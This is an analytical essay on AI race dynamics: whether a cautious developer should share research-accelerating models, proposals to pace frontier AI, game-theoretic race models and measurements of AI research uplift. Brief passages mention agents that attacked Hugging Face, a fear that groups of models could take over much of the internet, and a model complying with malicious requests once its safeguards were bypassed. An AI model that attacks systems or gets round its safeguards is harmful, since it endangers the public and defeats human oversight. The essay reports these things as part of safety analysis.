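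When respondents estimated speed instead of value, the median was 3, but people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. Separately, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and found that AI reduced the time their tasks took by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on real uplift. Even the 2 in the example may be too high for 2026. METR noted in July that Anthropic, in the report on its Mythos model, put the company's overall research speed-up "well short of" 2, although METR's later estimate was about 2.

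*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* argues that agents help most with experiments and least with conceptual problems. The August study is consistent with this, since each of its ten faults had a score that an agent could raise. If the needed safety work includes 12 months that AI can't shorten, adding outside researchers doesn't change the outcome in the example.

The case for wide access also depends on outsiders' findings not helping a less cautious rival much. A paper on why models ignore instructions may show a careless developer how to build a more useful product.

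| Illustrative case, model shared | Safety speed-up | Rival speed-up | Safety margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders add nothing | 2 | 1.5 | −4 |
| Outsiders add the full half-point | 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.8 |
| Outsiders add a little less | 2.3 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Their findings also help the rival | 2.5 | 1.65 | −1.0 |
| 12 months of safety work are fixed | 2.5 on the rest | 1.5 | −6.4 |

The break-even speed-up is 2.4, so +0.8 leaves almost no room for error. It is also worse than the +6 the developer got by keeping the model private, but that figure rests on the assumption that the rival had no other AI to use.

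### Rivals that have their own models

If Anthropic refuses to help OpenAI or Google DeepMind, researchers there can use their own companies' models, including unreleased ones, but academics can only use what somebody sells or publishes. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, complains that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs are "essentially unable to access state-of-the-art systems" built on them. His claim is too strong for models on general sale, which universities can buy, but it is right about unreleased models and the computing power needed to train comparable ones.

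If Anthropic refuses access in the example, the rival and outside safety researchers both switch to their next best models. The rival's speed-up falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so it arrives after 21.4 months. The outside researchers' speed-up falls from 2.5 to 2.2, which lowers the overall safety speed-up to 2.4. The safety work then takes 20 months and finishes 1.4 months before the rival arrives, a slightly better margin than sharing would give. But if the outside researchers' next best model gives them a speed-up of only 1.9, the overall figure is 2.3 and the margin shrinks to 0.6 months, slightly worse than with sharing.

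When close substitutes are available, refusing access no longer gains several months. It gains or loses a few weeks, depending on who has the worse fallback. If other sellers copied the restriction, outsiders would lose access to every leading model, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep their own. But smaller careless developers, who are part of the reason for the restriction, would also lose access.

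Substitutes aren't always close, either. Anthropic's head of product management told Goldman that Fable scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other leading models. She was promoting her company's product, but Lambert, who wasn't selling it, also called it "definitely the smartest model available to the general public". While a model has a lead like that, rivals probably lose something by going without it.

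Lambert also argues, in *6 months to live for open models* (2026), that restrictions stop honest users but not determined ones. He points out that outsiders got unauthorised access to Mythos even during its most limited trial. An American ban on powerful open-weight models, he argues, would hamper everyone who obeyed the law but do little against bad actors, who could still download such models from China. Imperfect restrictions could still delay a rival, however, because a rival that has to hide its use of a model may use it less. If that keeps its speed-up at 1.4 instead of 1.5, it arrives six weeks later.

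### Power in a few companies

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, thinks Anthropic chose the opposite of the safe path. He argues that Anthropic lets itself use its top model for frontier research but hinders others who try, so the frontier still advances and the "power imbalance increases". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is "net negative for humanity".

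The safety margin doesn't measure concentration of power, so it could be large even if one company controlled the most powerful AI and answered to nobody. Someone who fears that outcome could reasonably accept a smaller margin to avoid it.

Ball mainly fears a government monopoly on AI. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he describes society as an information-processing system in which everyone helps work out how to handle each new level of capability. He thinks a small circle of officials would do this badly because they know too little. He also thinks that wide use gives banks, universities and whole industries a stake in AI, which makes it harder for a government to seize. Lambert expects that no state will let a private company keep sole control of such a powerful technology. He thinks AI will end up either in government hands or open, and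 he would prefer it to be open.

Selling access to a model lets many people use it but gives them little control over it, because the seller keeps the weights and can close the account. Ball had used Fable only briefly in June when a US government order restricted access and he lost it. People keep control of a model only if they can download it, but careless developers can also use open weights without anyone watching. Even Ball calls himself only a "spiritual supporter" of open source for digital models, because he finds the economics and the national security problems "pretty rough". Lambert admits that it is hard to know what to do about open models as capable as Mythos.

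A supporter of restriction can also answer that spreading power helps protect people from anyone who would use it to coerce them, but doesn't protect them from accidents. If any one of ten developers could cause a catastrophe through carelessness, it doesn't necessarily help that the other nine have equally good models.

Howard has suggested addressing the imbalance directly with a rule that bars the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research but lets everyone else do so. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) reproduced. But the frontier could still advance. OpenAI could use Anthropic's model to build a better one. OpenAI would then have to stop using its own model for frontier research, but Anthropic could use it to retake the lead, and so on. The rule would spread power more evenly, but it would give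 the careless rival in the example its full speed-up, and somebody would have to check that the leader obeyed it.

### Paying for safety work

Konwinski says that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. Ball writes, in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), that developers earn back much of this cost in the first few months of broad availability, before competitors catch up and margins fall. A cautious developer that can't sell its models may therefore be unable to afford to train the next one.

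Some safety research needs a model that only its developer has. In one part of the August study, Chen and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours the agent found a method that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run this experiment unless Anthropic had given them the early version.

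But Ball was writing about government limits on who may use a model at all, which would cost far more than withholding one kind of help. If a restriction affects 0.03 per cent of traffic, the direct loss of revenue is probably trivial. The indirect loss might be larger, since a customer who no longer trusts the model for one job may take other jobs elsewhere too.

Most of the money doesn't go to safety either. Anthropic's safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in the sample week in July. If that share held for new spending, about $94 of every extra $100 spent on research compute would go to other work, which includes making models more capable. Sales revenue is a much better argument for keeping a cautious company in business than for serving its rivals.

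### Whether rivals adopt safety methods

If a careless rival picks up good safety methods as easily as it picks up faster code, spillover makes it safer as well as quicker. Anthropic published the software from the August study so that others can use it to "align their own models". The experiments covered open models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Z.ai. This shows that the methods work on rivals' models, at least small ones, but neither the paper nor the announcement names a company that has adopted them.

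Petri, an older Anthropic tool, has had longer to spread. It uses one model to hold many realistic conversations with a second, and a third to judge whether the second misbehaved. Anthropic released it in October 2025, after using its earlier auditing agents in a joint exercise with OpenAI. By January "a range of research efforts" had adopted Petri, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), but the user Anthropic names, then and later, is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the industry will see its results as neutral, which removes one reason for a rival to avoid it.

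The Model Context Protocol is Anthropic's published standard for connecting models to other software. OpenAI and Google both adopted it within months of its release because customers wanted it.

Safety methods have spread in the same way when they also improved the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, and Meta later used more than 1.4 million human comparisons between answers to train Llama 2-Chat. In its V3 technical report, DeepSeek described using constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against written principles, and credited it with better scores on subjective tests. So even a developer with a failing safety grade will adopt a published method. But in the US government's test, DeepSeek's later R1-0528 still complied with nearly all overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing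 safeguards, so DeepSeek may have adopted only the safety methods that improved its product.

Fewer developers have adopted practices that cost money and bring no commercial benefit. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still hadn't published a full one.

The August methods have a better chance than most of being adopted by careless developers, who have little reason to refuse them. The method for Opus 4.8 needed only about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public data, and the agents had to discard any method that clearly made the small models worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The methods might not work, however. When Anthropic tried the winning method from its April study on a production model, it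 found no statistically significant improvement, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Most of this spread doesn't depend on selling the model that did the research. A rival can read the paper, download the training data and apply the fix without a Claude account. Anthropic could therefore publish every safety method its agents find and still refuse to help rivals build stronger models. Wide access also lets outsiders run such agents themselves and look for faults that Anthropic hasn't thought of.

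## The case that only limits on every developer can work

A developer gains little by withholding its best model if its rivals have good ones of their own. People who hold the third position therefore want to limit how fast all developers make their models more powerful, which they call *pacing*.

Supporters of universal limits see a prisoner's dilemma in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better commercially by carrying on, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a petition for pacing AI development accept that no company can afford to slow down alone.

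In the worked example, sharing the model gave a safety margin of −4 months. Suppose a rule bars everyone from using AI to speed up capabilities research but allows it for safety research. The rival takes its original 30 months, the safety work takes 24, and the margin is +6 months. That is as good as keeping the model private, and outside safety researchers can use the model too. Somebody would have to distinguish the two kinds of research, but an inspector who can ask what an experiment is for might do this better than a classifier that is given only code.

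### What supporters of pacing have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its first 1,134 signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

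The letter's signatories say only that society "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads this as a request to prepare for a future slowdown. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described the letter less accurately, as a request to slow down until humans can control the models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself, for two reasons. First, progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of models might do if it were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

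Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that "an extra year or two", spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
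2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says that some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

### What had come of the proposals by December 2026

The first step has gone furthest. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed pacing too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

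On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It also leaves out Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

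In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

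Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exemption for safety work. The wait applies only to the new model, so researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose the old model makes them 1.4 times as fast and the new one would make them 1.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, they would do work that would have taken 84 days with the new model, so the company would lose six days. If the new model would have made them 2.8 times as fast, the company would lose 45 days. The wait therefore slows a company most when the new model is a big advance. A law would also have to specify whether rivals that buy the model must wait. Otherwise a rival could use the model for capabilities research before the developer could.

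Anthropic has also delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the worked example, the margin depends on when the careless rival arrives. A delay by the cautious developer helps only if the rival also delays or has to wait longer for a better model to buy or copy.

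Rivals show little sign of waiting. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, before it put further frontier releases on hold.

No American law limits the pace of AI development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled but could advance when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. President Trump could still veto a bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

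Some critics object to who would set the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A limit that binds everyone equally tends to keep the leader in front. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, worries that nobody would control the regulator and that large companies with many lawyers would shape its rules (quoted in Freedom Bunker). Having Congress set the limit would weaken Karpf's objection but strengthen Le Pogam's.

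### Developers in other countries

A limit on American companies does not bind their foreign rivals. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American slowdown longer than that would put Chinese developers ahead if they kept their pace. He therefore wants to combine pacing with chip export controls and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

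That combination makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which doesn't slow AI development in either country.

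Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute the idea that the United States must race until China agrees to stop. They argue that the United States might lose such a race, that the race could start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and through cooperation, so they don't accept that action by one side is useless.

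### Gan's model of the race

In his paper, Gan tries to calculate how much competition speeds developers up, and how much one of them could achieve by slowing down alone. He imagines three identical laboratories in a race that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its speed is

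dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is a laboratory's total compute, x is the share it uses for capabilities research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F. φ(F) rises tenfold during the race, because better models help more with research. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times as much research compute only doubles the speed.

Total compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that spends a smaller share of it on research reaches the later stages later, when it has more compute. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 per cent therefore delays the end by only four months, from month 18 to month 22.

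The *hazard*, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and this danger grows with speed. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay gives this knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model.

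Each of the three laboratories chooses its research share to maximise its own expected payoff. A catastrophe wipes out all three, whichever causes it. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a business of some value and has a chance of winning a large commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Now suppose a laboratory considers taking one more month. If a common rule delays everyone, nobody loses ground, and the only cost is waiting longer for profits. Gan puts this cost at 0.25 per cent a month, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard, added up over the whole race, by at least 0.0025. A laboratory that slows down alone needs a reduction of at least

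Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.0075 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083.

N is the number of laboratories (3) and r is the loss from each month of waiting. The first term is three times r because a laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove together. The second term is the reduced chance of winning the prize, where κ is the improvement in the odds from each month of head start (0.075) and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). A racing laboratory would therefore need 33 times as much safety in return to accept a month's delay.

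| Case in Gan's model | Share of compute on capabilities research | Length of race in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The common rule comes close to a ban on capabilities research. Progress continues only because compute keeps growing. By month 69 compute has doubled more than eleven times, so 0.06 per cent of it is more than all the compute a laboratory had at the start. The version that caps the delay at 12 months is closer to Amodei's "extra year or two", and it still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

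If only one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. A milder cut by one laboratory falls about as far short of the same cut by all three. If one laboratory cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk is 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do.

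Most of the benefit of acting alone comes from the laboratory's own models. Each laboratory causes a third of the danger, and by Gan's formula the risk would fall to about 61 per cent even if the rivals didn't slow at all. The rivals do slow a little, because one competitor has almost dropped out, which makes a head start slightly less valuable to the other two.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord. If audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, but faster racing would offset part of the benefit of the extra safety work.

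Gan's results for different numbers of laboratories imply that if a leading developer's models help a fourth company reach the frontier, the other three race harder as well. This is an argument for not helping companies that are behind. The result assumes that the industry's total hazard stays fixed at any given research share. If each additional laboratory instead adds its own danger, some may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases he tried.

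### Why complete sharing slows the race

The three laboratories in the model keep their discoveries to themselves. When Gan instead assumes that each publishes every capability finding immediately, they slow down as much as they do under the common rule, even though nobody forces them to.

A laboratory that publishes everything gains no lead from extra research, so there is no contest for the prize. Its research also moves all three laboratories forward, so it has to count all the danger that its research adds, whereas a secretive laboratory counts only a third. The laboratory that publishes therefore accepts a month's delay on the same terms as it would under the common rule.

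This seems to reverse the case against spillover, but only if sharing is complete and immediate. Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short. A laboratory that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. Any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can also read what it publishes, which the model does not include.

Selling access to a model falls much further short of full sharing. Customers get the model's help but not the methods that produced it, and usually only after the seller has been using the model for some time. Releasing a model's weights is also partial sharing, since it doesn't reveal everything the developer learned while making the model. Gan doesn't calculate the effects of partial sharing, so we can't tell from his result whether selling a research-accelerating model slows the race or speeds it up.

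His laboratories also agree about the danger. If one of them saw no danger, it would go on researching as fast as it could, and complete sharing would pass the results to everyone. So sharing restrains competitors who fear the same disaster, but not the careless rival on whom the spillover argument depends.

### What Gan assumes

The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of laboratories are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgement. Gan then assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capabilities research, and set κ so that they would choose to. He also assumed the growth of compute, the tenfold rise in research productivity, the size of the prize and the split between the two kinds of danger. The 69 months are a result that depends on all these assumptions, and he calls the scenario illustrative.

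The gap between racing and a common rule remains under many changes to these numbers. If racing takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule takes 84. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. But if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose a 50 per cent share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the risk in his model should be higher than general estimates, because it applies only if a full-speed race happens.

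The most important assumption for spillover in Gan's calibration is that better models make capabilities research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. This is an extreme version of the spillover argument's first premise. If AI also sped up safety work, waiting while the models were still weak would probably gain less. If safety knowledge did not grow during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger. Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time is therefore central to the case for pacing.

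### Hidden progress makes an agreement harder to keep

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They study two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, whereas the laboratories in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it.

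In the model, the level of AI capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable company stays below that level. The further the company goes above it, the more likely a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes.

The companies race if the danger is low and slow down without government pressure if it is high. In between, either can happen, so a company's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. A law or a public agreement might help in that middle range by changing those expectations, even if its penalties were weak.

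When the companies do pace themselves, the one behind races to catch up. The leader stops at a chosen distance above the safe level and waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once the companies are equally capable, both pause unless they are already too far above the safe level. Helping the company behind would therefore bring it sooner to the point where both might stop. This would add no danger on the way, because in the model only the most capable AI creates risk. But the model also assumes that both companies understand the danger equally well, and a careless company that caught up might not stop.

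Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company can hide its newest capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. This is a problem for Musk's suggestion that companies carry on with research and hold back the results. It is also a drawback of restricting access, because a company that keeps its best model to itself denies rivals the model's help but gives them reason to suspect that it is pulling ahead.

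Embedded evaluators could reduce this conflict by reporting how capable the hidden models are without letting rivals use them. The evaluators would have to be free to publish information about those capabilities, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that a company may object.

### How people behave when they fall behind

Both papers describe companies that calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338.

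Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, the two players each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, far more than a single round paid. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

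Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, so their main findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not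 significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). This pattern did not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe.

If developers behave the same way, withholding a model could make a rival more careless by leaving it further behind. Helping the rival catch up might then make it more careful, or at least remove one excuse for neglecting safety. But players who chose Unsafe in the first round, when nobody was behind, also tended to choose it later. A developer with the same tendency might use the help to go faster without becoming safer.

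The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer could harm people who had no part in its decision. Neither player could help the other move faster, so the experiment did not test whether help from a leader makes a rival more careful.

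## How much a rival gains from access to a better model

The worked example assumes, for illustration, that a careless rival does research 1.5 times as fast once it gets the cautious developer's model. A real figure could refer to any of three quantities: how much more code the rival writes, how much faster its research goes, or how much faster its research goes than it would with the next best model. A restriction can only take away the last, the marginal uplift. Nearly all published measurements are of code or total research speed, so they are indirect evidence of what a restriction would achieve.

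### From more code to faster research

Suppose a project takes a researcher 12 weeks, half of it coding, and a model makes coding three times as fast. The six weeks of coding shrink to two, the other six weeks stay as they were, and the project takes eight weeks. The researcher is 1.5 times as fast. In general,

researcher uplift = 1 / (1 − β + β/g),

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI and g is the speed-up in coding. If β is one half, uplift can never reach 2, because the six weeks of other work remain.

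This assumes that a project needs as much code as it did before. When code gets cheaper, though, researchers write more of it, perhaps to run an extra experiment. Kwa's July estimate for Anthropic allows for this with a number σ, which measures how well extra code can make up for less of everything else:

researcher uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0, extra code is useless on its own, and the formula reduces to the simpler one above. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^β, so tripling coding speed gives an uplift of √3, or about 1.73, compared with 1.5 at σ = 0.

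Kwa doesn't know σ or g for Anthropic, only that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as before. If σ is 0.5, they must be coding 23 times as fast and spending 17 per cent of their time on it. If σ is 2, they must be coding 4.8 times as fast and spending 83 per cent of their time on it. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases, 2.75 in the first and 2.91 in the second. Kwa attributes the similarity to a mathematical coincidence that happens when code output has grown about sevenfold or eightfold.

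Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. His original figure of 2.8 assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that new code is as good as old code. If AI mostly speeds up code where mistakes matter little, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, and correcting for that as well gives an uplift of about 2. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

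Among open-source developers, much less of the extra code ends up in a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both local and remote coding agents changed as follows:

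| Measure of output | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

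The likely reason is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. In Kwa's formula, a σ that low would mean that Anthropic's researchers code more than 100 times as fast as they used to, which he finds implausible. But the σ in his formula doesn't measure quite the same thing as the one in the GitHub study. A researcher can run an experiment once and throw the code away, whereas somebody has to check code before thousands of people install it. The study also leaves out software that companies keep for internal use, which includes much of the code that AI developers use to train models. Its figure of 1.3 is therefore a good reason not to treat lines of code as progress, but it isn't an estimate of how much a rival's research would speed up.

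### METR's trials with and without AI

Randomised trials should avoid some of these problems, because they measure how long people take. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it.

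The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and the 47 new developers took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

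METR (2026) regards these results as unreliable, mainly because the developers who valued AI most were the most likely to stay away. Some refused to take part if they might have to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and participants who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured but can't say by how much.

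Even a perfect trial of this sort would compare AI with no AI, so it wouldn't measure marginal uplift.

### Open research questions

The coding figures matter less if agents can also do the rest of a researcher's job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

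The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

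Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and stronger models than Opus 4.8 are now available. But other evidence also indicates that models are much better at some parts of research than others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from Epoch AI, gives "No" as the early answer. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users.

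This limits the gain more for a rival with few good researchers than for one that has good researchers but needs help with engineering.

### What developers measure inside their own companies

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work have risen quickly, and the evidence for them has improved. In February 2026, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that its models couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI had not brought it close to a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and that most of the gain was in engineering rather than research judgement. In July, it said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration either.

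According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic's models be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. By November, Anthropic had written in its filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company already has.

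That assessment has superseded the April finding. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index of model capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae. That would put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.7, close to the 1.8 that Kwa's method gave for the second quarter of 2026. However, Kwa's baseline was a time before coding agents, while METR's includes months when staff already had them.

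The 1.9 figure is sensitive to METR's choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The drop may be because the others have sped up less than Anthropic, even though many of them could buy Claude. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

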